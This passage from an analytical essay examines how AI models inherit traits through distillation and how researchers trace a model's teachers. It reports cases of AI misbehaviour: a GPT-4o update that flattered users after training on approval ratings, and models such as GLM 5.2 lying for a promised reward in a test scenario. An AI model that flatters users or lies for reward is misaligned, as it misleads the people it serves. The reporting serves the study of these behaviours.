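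These links are becoming harder to trace. Models that disclosed their training data made up 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Even a disclosed dataset may have been made with models that are hard to identify. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) notes that listing the models behind an open model such as Olmo 3 requires searching its report, model cards and code for models that read, rewrote or judged the data, then repeating the search for each of those models.

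### Conversations with users

Popularity affects training more directly when a company trains models on its own customers' conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic may both do this with consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. A popular product therefore gives its maker more training material than an unpopular one, whichever is better.

Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in a speech published in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026) that one advantage of the leading American companies is the more valuable data they get back from use. ByteDance also has plenty of usage data. Its Doubao models processed over 180 trillion tokens a day by June 2026, according to 世界新聞網's *反擊美相關指控 張一鳴：字節跳動內部拒絕AI模型蒸餾*. One day's traffic is more than five times the size of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining corpus, although much of it will be repetitive or belong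 to business customers.

How much of the old model's character the new one inherits depends on whether the developer reuses the users' questions or the old model's replies. If the developer keeps only the questions and has the new model answer them, the old model's popularity affects which subjects the training data covers but hardly affects the style of the answers. Keeping the replies that users liked repeats the curation that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, so the users' preferences accumulate over successive models.

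In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI later said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The case shows that users' taste for flattery can reach the next version of a model through their ratings, without a rival copying the model.

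### Teachers that nobody can buy

Some influential teachers have no customers. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with almost two trillion parameters, and said it had served as the teacher for the smaller Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released Maverick but not Behemoth. Google similarly used an unnamed teacher to pretrain Gemma 3. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that Gemma 3's post-training also relied on a large teacher that Google had already trained to follow instructions. The in-house specialist models that taught DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra likewise existed mainly to produce a better student.

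The market cannot select directly among such teacher models. Customers can keep Google in business, which lets it afford a large teacher, but that model's traits depend on what Google's engineers measured when they built it. A company still selects among teachers when it trains several candidates and keeps the one whose students do best. It makes that choice without using sales figures, and outsiders cannot observe how different the candidates were.

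### The best model is not always the best teacher

Even a developer with access to every model would not always want the strongest as a teacher. For *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and fine-tuned five small students on each set of answers. Within several model families, a medium-sized model was a better teacher than a larger one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for instance, outperformed the 405-billion-parameter version as a teacher.

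Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with six open models as teachers for one 4-billion-parameter student, using a mixed set of instructions. On two tests of following instructions, the student averaged 5.7 after learning from GPT-4, 14.9 after learning from Gemma 2 9B, and 16.2 after learning from Qwen2.5 72B. GPT-4 writes shorter answers, and the researchers suspect that the models grading the tests gave longer answers higher scores. But the gap was just as wide on the one score that corrects for length, where the student got 6.6 with GPT-4 as its teacher and 19.2 with Qwen.

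Later work on reasoning supports this. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) chose teachers by a score that combines the variety of their answers with their fit to the student. Compared with using the best-performing teacher, this improved students' results by 7 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems and 2 per cent on a harder set. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested a different measure of fit on six candidate teachers, including DeepSeek-R1 and a small open model from OpenAI, and its choices came close to those trial and error would have produced. Nathan Lambert observed in August 2026 that the makers of the leading fully open reasoning datasets had struggled to switch to the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher was often "a smaller, surprising model" (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

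If fit matters this much, selection could push style back towards the human corpus. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate teacher reword some problems, then picks the teacher whose wording is most predictable to the pretrained student. A student fresh from pretraining is best at predicting text that resembles its corpus, which is still largely human for many models. The method would therefore tend to reject teachers with an unusual style and favour those whose writing is closest to the student's pretraining text.

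Choosing teachers by fit also favors models related to the student. Xu and colleagues found that a small Gemma 2 base model did best with answers from its own instruction-tuned version. Those two models started from the same weights, the condition under which subliminal learning can pass on hidden traits. A developer who picks teachers by fit may therefore give the student fewer conspicuous habits from unrelated models but more hidden traits from its own family.

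### What terms and licences permit

Developers who respect terms of use can train only on the outputs of models that allow it. *Agaram 2.5B* and *TraceForge* (2026), a study of how to generate reasoning examples, describe some of the conditions their developers faced. OpenRouter's *AI Models That Allow Distillation and Training* lists the models whose terms explicitly permit these uses, ranked by usage.

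| Model or service | Training other models on its outputs |
|---|---|
| Most commercial model services, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* | Forbidden if the new model competes |
| Sarvam AI, an Indian developer | Requires written permission |
| indic-ocr, a model that reads text in images | A model trained substantially on its outputs counts as a derivative |
| Qwen3.8-Max, according to *TraceForge* | Permitted |
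| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to OpenRouter | Explicitly permitted |

Such terms do affect which models become teachers. The makers of the Tamil model let Claude, GPT and Gemini plan the work, write code and even write the users' side of training conversations, but they let only open models write the replies that the student would learn from. *TraceForge* took every training example from Qwen3.8-Max, which it calls the strongest model its makers were allowed to distil from. Both teams selected for quality, but from a pool that excluded the leading American models.

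Compliance is imperfect even among developers who try. An audit of the Tamil model's fine-tuning data found text from the excluded models in two places. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face tend to become more permissive from parent model to descendant, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms.

A permissively licensed model can also pass on traits from a model whose developer did not permit training on its outputs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was at the top of OpenRouter's list of permitted teachers, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was third. According to an unconfirmed report by The Information, both relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs. If the report is right, a developer could obey every licence and still train a model that picks up Astra's traits indirectly. OpenAI's terms would then delay Astra's influence by a generation and dilute it, but not stop it.

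### ByteDance's refusal

In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI research team not to improve models by distilling competitors' systems. He said ByteDance should be willing to "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals", according to Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*. 世界新聞網 reports that the ban also covers open models and that the company monitors its staff's use of outside models to enforce it.

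Zhu gave the reasons in December. He expects distillation to lose value as models do more of their thinking in forms that people cannot read. He also argued that distillation hides mistakes, because a model improves quickly when a team adds several trillion tokens of good distilled text in post-training, and the team can no longer tell whether its pretraining was any good.

Hindustan Times reports that Zhang acknowledged ByteDance was falling behind because of the refusal, and that the company could accept this because it has other sources of revenue. The article also cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that Chinese models' lag behind American ones, now three to six months, could almost double without distillation. If he is right, a start-up without other revenue would find it hard to follow ByteDance's example, and competition would favour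 companies that distil. This selection among developers would keep distillation common even if many engineers share Zhu's doubts.

ByteDance is the opposite kind of exception, a commercially successful developer with no model on NVIDIA's list of outside teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its language-model business reportedly earned more than those of all other Chinese developers combined, yet the list includes Alibaba and three other Chinese developers instead. Nearly all of ByteDance's models are closed, so despite their commercial success they were not obvious teachers for a company that wanted open ones.

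### The breeding objection

All these choices are made by people, which returns to Boudry and Friederich's point that AI developers resemble breeders. 

Developers can reject a teacher model's traits. DeepSeek did this when it had Claude write politically acceptable answers about dissidents, and Claude's success as a product did not affect the attitude those answers expressed. Developers can also discard most of a teacher's output. Zhu estimated that producing 100 trillion tokens of usable synthetic text may take 1,000 trillion tokens of output, which would mean discarding 90% of it.

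The objection is weaker against the bypass argument than against Hendrycks's prediction of selfish systems, because the bypass argument already assumes a breeder. The equation for the flattery illustration includes S and w but has no term for who does the choosing, and Gilestro allows a laboratory, a company or an automated pipeline to pick the parents. If a developer selects against flattery, S becomes negative, and the same leverage then removes flattery faster than a return to the human corpus would.

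Selection can pass on unwanted traits that a developer doesn't measure or that its tests reward by mistake. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) reconstructed which post-training datasets were derived from others and traced how *benchmark contamination*, the presence of test questions in training data, passed between them. Contaminated data raise a student model's test scores, so a developer who chooses datasets by those scores will tend to choose contaminated ones, even though it would reject them if it knew. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward similarly favored flattery, but flattery is easy to notice and users complained at once. DeepSeek had an obvious reason to check political answers, but probably less reason to check how readily Claude abandons an opinion when a user pushes back. If it didn't check, the student may have learned that tendency along with the coding.

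### How large the selection differential could be

S is very likely positive for the skills that developers look for. Suppose a skill is normally distributed among 20 candidate teachers. The best teacher is then expected to be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. If terms of use or blocked accounts rule out the top three, the best remaining teacher is expected to be only 0.9 standard deviations above the average, so restricting access to a few leading models could halve S.

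For flattery, the size of S depends on how strongly flattery correlates with coding skill, which is unknown. If the correlation were 0.2 and the candidates' rates of flattery had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, choosing the best coder of the 20 would give an S of about 1.9 points. With influence weights of 0.4 to 0.7, like those estimated for judgement, the average rate of flattery would settle between 1.2 and 4.4 points above the human rate. An S of 4 points, as in the original illustration, would require a correlation of about 0.43. The correlation could also be negative, in which case copying the best coder would reduce flattery. Training on users' approval selects for flattery directly and could give a larger S, but only within the company that runs the product.

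Licences may produce a more predictable shift, because openly available models differ systematically from closed ones. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese developers supplied the base for 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026. If DeepSeek did train on the politically acceptable answers it collected, their caution about dissidents is now part of a model family whose newest members head the list of permitted teachers. A developer elsewhere who picks one of these models for its licence and coding ability could pass on that caution without considering politics.

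## Comparisons of released models: signs of shared descent

If the bypass argument is right, released models should resemble their teachers, and anyone who can query a model can look for this resemblance. Finding its cause is harder, because shared web pages or shared goals can also make models alike.

### Family trees from short continuations

Biologists estimate how closely two populations are related by comparing how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applied the same calculation to language models, treating a fragment of text as the gene and its possible continuations as the variants.

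They took lines of mathematics and computer code from recent collections, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and cut each line off after 20 to 100 characters. Each model continued 128 of these fragments, 32 times each. Only the first four characters of a continuation counted, because models divide words into tokens differently. If P₁(a|g) and P₂(a|g) are the frequencies with which two models continue fragment g with a, their similarity is

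Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where each sum covers all fragments and continuations. Suppose one model continues "The results were" with "promising" 60 per cent of the time, "mixed" 30 and "poor" 10, while another uses the same words 30, 60 and 10 per cent of the time. The top of the fraction is 0.37 and the bottom is 0.46, so the similarity is 0.80. The negative logarithm of this number serves as a distance. A standard algorithm then builds a tree by repeatedly joining the closest pair, after allowing for how far each member is from all the other models.

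Yax and colleagues tried the method on five Mistral-family models whose history is public, and it reconstructed their relationships correctly. It also sorted 111 open and 45 closed models largely into their real families. But it placed OPT, Pythia and one version of Falcon close together, although none descends from another. Their developers had all used versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a short distance can come from shared web text alone.

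A tree also gives every model a single line of ancestors, but Nemotron 3 Ultra learned mathematics from DeepSeek's models and conversation from GLM-5, so no position on the tree would be correct for it. The distances between models partly reflect ability. Yax and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in benchmark scores from a model's similarity to other models, even for families they had left out when fitting the prediction.

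### Recognising a model by its prose

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which model had written an answer. They used 10,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all since replaced by newer versions. The classifier was right on 97.1 per cent of new answers, against 20 per cent for guessing. It still reached 88.9 per cent when trained and tested on answers whose words had been shuffled, and 91.8 per cent on answers that another model had translated into Chinese.

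These models had clearly not all become copies of one leader. However, a classifier can tell models apart by a small, consistent difference, and the first token of an answer was enough for it to be right about half the time. Comparing the answers directly better shows how far apart the models were. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, two answers to the same prompt averaged 0.50 when they came from different models and 0.66 when they came from the same one. A measure based on meaning gave a wider gap, with 0.22 for different models and 0.48 for the same one. It is hard to say whether different developers' models are unusually alike without a comparable figure for pairs of human writers.

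Sun and colleagues also ran two fine-tuning experiments that separate the teacher's effect from the base model's. In one, they fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the other, they fine-tuned copies of the Qwen2.5 base model on answers from either Llama or Gemma, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. Right after fine-tuning, a model's prose depends much more on whose answers it learned from than on its base. In Shimabucoro and colleagues' experiments, answers grew longer whichever model had written the examples, but word choice evidently follows the teacher.

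For released models, Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on all but one model and recorded which of the others the omitted model's answers most resembled. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 for this version of the test. The classifier attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and it also most often attributed Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT. It attributed 76 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and 55.9 per cent of ChatGPT's to Phi-4.

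Phi-4 learned from GPT-4, so its resemblance to ChatGPT is expected. But GPT-4o came out months before Phi-4 and cannot have learned from it, so a model's closest match need not be its teacher. The classifier also must assign each text to one of the five models it was trained to recognize, even if none is very similar. ChatGPT could be the most common match because other models learned from it, or because its writing was the most ordinary.

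### Mistakes in common

Examiners suspect copying when two students give the same wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to models with a measure called CAPA. CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance from two models' agreement on multiple-choice questions, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. It calculates agreement from the probabilities each model gives to the options, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

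Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models became more alike as the models became more capable. This could be because developers trained their models on the outputs of the same few models. It could also be because some questions are harder for every model, which CAPA doesn't adjust for. CAPA's estimate of chance agreement assumes that unrelated models make their mistakes on random questions.

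Suppose a test has four options per question, and two unrelated models each answer 80 per cent correctly. Under CAPA, their expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60 per cent of the rest right, they will agree on 70.7 per cent. Their CAPA score is then 0.15 instead of zero, although neither has learned from the other. The most capable models may also fail mainly on questions with a faulty answer key, so they would be marked wrong on the same questions.

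Similarity between models can affect later training, whatever its cause. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen2.5 model marked a small Qwen2.5's answers correct 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama's 67 per cent, although the Llama scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. A developer who uses a model to rank training answers may therefore favour that model's relatives without intending to.

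Another result gives developers a reason to choose a teacher from outside the student's model family. When a weaker model labelled the training data for a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two usually made different mistakes. Studies of fit between teacher and student support choosing a teacher from the same family, but they concern how a teacher words its answers rather than which answers it gets right.

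### Tracing a student to its teacher

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that word-for-word overlap does not reliably identify a model's teacher, although student models tended to favour the same sequences of parts of speech as their teachers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, had much more success by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself.

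Each candidate teacher answers a set of questions. The researchers then measure how well the old and new versions of the student predict each answer, using the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability that the version gave to the token. Suppose this loss falls from 1.2 in the old version to 0.9 in the new one on teacher A's answers, and from 1.0 to 0.9 on teacher B's. The new version predicts both teachers' answers equally well, but the loss fell more on A's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

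Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 small students they trained themselves. Their method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time, while using the new version's loss alone gave the right answer for only two of the 19. In a further test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven released models known to have learned from it.

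The method failed for all seven when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Companies hide the exact reasoning of leading closed models, so the method is weakest for the teachers they most often complain that others copy. It is also less reliable when the true teacher may not be among the candidates. In tests on teachers that the researchers had not used to set the threshold for a positive result, it was correct in 46 of 76 cases.

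They then applied the method to models whose teachers are unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, R1 was clearly the best match. The dates fit, since R1 came out in January 2025, between the QwQ-32B preview in November 2024 and the final model in March 2025. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top, but the earlier DeepSeek model used for comparison was much less suitable.

A second test relies on o1's tendency to use unusual characters. R1 scored more than ten times as high as models that Rawat and colleagues had deliberately trained on o1's answers. A gap that large may reflect the poor comparison model more than any copying. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary. One of them works for OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

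*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for individual reasoning steps. It attributes a step to the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the student did before distillation. This could show which of a student's behaviors are new, but it requires access to the teacher and to the student before and after distillation.

### Models that give the wrong name

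Some models identify as ChatGPT or Claude when they are neither. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports a survey in which 102 models each answered 56 requests in English or Chinese with no system prompt. More than a third gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77 per cent of the time, Kimi K2.5 39 per cent and DeepSeek V3 16 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in answer to one Chinese question and named DeepSeek as its developer in answer to another.

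A model can learn the wrong name from the web, so these answers don't prove that its developers chose to train it on another model's outputs. Chatbot conversations that people post online often include the chatbot's name. A base model continuing a conversation between a user and an AI assistant will tend to use the name it has seen most often in that position, unless post-training teaches it another. One reader of the survey pointed out that models trained on text from before 2022, and never told their own names, sometimes claimed to be Siri or Alexa.

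The overall share of model-written text on the web matters less here than its share of the passages in which an assistant gives its name. Suppose one in 1,000 model-written documents contains such a passage, compared with one in 100,000 human-written ones. If model-written text made up 1 per cent of the corpus, it would supply about half of these passages, and at 10 per cent it would supply 92 per cent. The most widely used chatbots probably appear in most of the conversations people post online, so their names could spread to other models even if no developer chose them as teachers.

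A model giving its own name is also weak evidence about its descent, because a developer can replace "Claude" with that name throughout the training data. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in four of ten answers on 17 July 2026. Three days later it made no such claim in 40 answers, which suggests that Moonshot had changed something in its service.

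More specific details can be better evidence. According to the same article, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that K3 could produce dated technical identifiers for Claude models. Claude models never give these identifiers when describing themselves, so K3 probably did not learn them from Claude's answers about itself. They may have come from software documentation, program code or records of requests. Only records of requests would suggest that Moonshot had collected data from Claude.

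### Telling the causes apart

Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models bear a "measurable resemblance" to American ones. Trees, classifiers and overlapping errors can measure resemblance, but none identifies its cause.

Even political similarities between models can come from the human corpus. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, likely because their training data included official Chinese writing. A model's caution about Chinese politics is therefore weak evidence that it learned from DeepSeek or Qwen. Developers also aim for high scores on the same benchmarks and train their models to be polite, careful assistants, which could make models more alike even if they shared no data.

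Vendors may sell the same conversations to several companies. This could matter a lot, since in the experiment with ChatGPT dialogues, one shared dataset made two unrelated models write almost alike. If the conversations came from Claude, the buyers' models would still inherit traits from Claude, as would models trained on Claude's text from the web. Both explanations therefore involve descent, but neither requires a developer to have deliberately chosen the teacher. Shared human text and shared goals could explain the similarities without descent.

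A watermark could rule out both rival explanations. The provider makes its model's word choices follow a secret statistical pattern, then checks whether a suspected student's answers follow it too. Neither human writing nor a common benchmark would produce the pattern. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), small Qwen2.5 students that learned from watermarked reasoning did as well at mathematics as one that learned from the same teacher without a watermark, so a copier would not notice the watermark through poor results. Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that further processing and training can weaken or remove watermarks.

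| Comparison | Shared human corpus | Same training goals | The teacher's text from vendors or the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, classifiers and error overlap in released models | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Change since an earlier version, as in Rawat and colleagues | Less likely | Less likely | Possible |
| Watermark in the student's answers | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible, unless each customer's text has its own mark |
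| One base model with two teachers, as in Sun and colleagues | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Comparison with the earlier version helps because that version already contains most of what the student learned from the human corpus. It cannot rule out the effects of human text added later or a change in the developer's aims. Only the last comparison rules out every alternative explanation, and it requires researchers to train the students themselves.

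### Honesty and censorship

Most of these methods measure wording or mistakes, and a model could write like Claude without being as honest as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* comes closer to comparing values. It tested seven models in situations where a lie would bring a reward. In one, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a document and says only candidates who answer yes will get the job. The table compares four of the models, with no identity assigned, on lying and on three stylistic habits in the same scenarios.

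| Percentage of answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies for the reward | Near 0 | Near 0 | 1 | 63–69 |
| Uses a preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Uses the word "genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 56 | 28 |
| Uses a long dash | 0 | 92 | 95 | 54 |

Kimi K3 was as honest as both Claude and GPT-5.2, so this result cannot show which of them K3 learned from, if either. K3's punctuation was much closer to GPT-5.2's than to Claude's. On seven of eight personality measures, K3's answers were statistically indistinguishable from Claude's, but GLM's matched Claude's almost as well. This is more consistent with a common idea of how an assistant should behave than with copying from Claude.

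Anthropic has accused the makers of both K3 and GLM of copying Claude. If both models learned from Claude, the large gap between them in lying would show that a student model doesn't always take on its teacher's honesty. However, the exchanges Anthropic counted for GLM's maker date from June and July 2026, which may be too late to have influenced GLM 5.2, which the researchers tested in July.

The amount of lying also depended heavily on the prompt. GLM's rate fell to 43 per cent when the system prompt contained only the date, and to 22 per cent when it said "You are Claude". Other assistant identities, including GLM's own name, lowered it to between 20 and 40 per cent, so the name Claude had no clear effect of its own. Researchers comparing two models' honesty would therefore have to decide first which prompt represents normal use.

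The name mattered more for censorship. GLM gave uncensored answers to 17 per cent of sensitive questions about China under its usual identity and to 85 per cent when told it was Claude. Prompts that placed its developer in the West raised the share to between 62 and 81 per cent. GLM had evidently learned how to answer openly but did not normally do it, so a test under one identity can miss behaviour that training has passed on.

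That behaviour may not have come from Claude's own answers. When GLM answered as "Claude", it said "I appreciate" in 61 per cent of the lying scenarios, while the real Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1 per cent. GLM also used long dashes in 93 per cent, and Sonnet used none. GLM may have been imitating an older Claude, or a popular idea of how Claude talks. A clearer test of inherited values would use a situation where Claude and GPT-5.2 behave differently, and compare K3 with the previous Kimi model.
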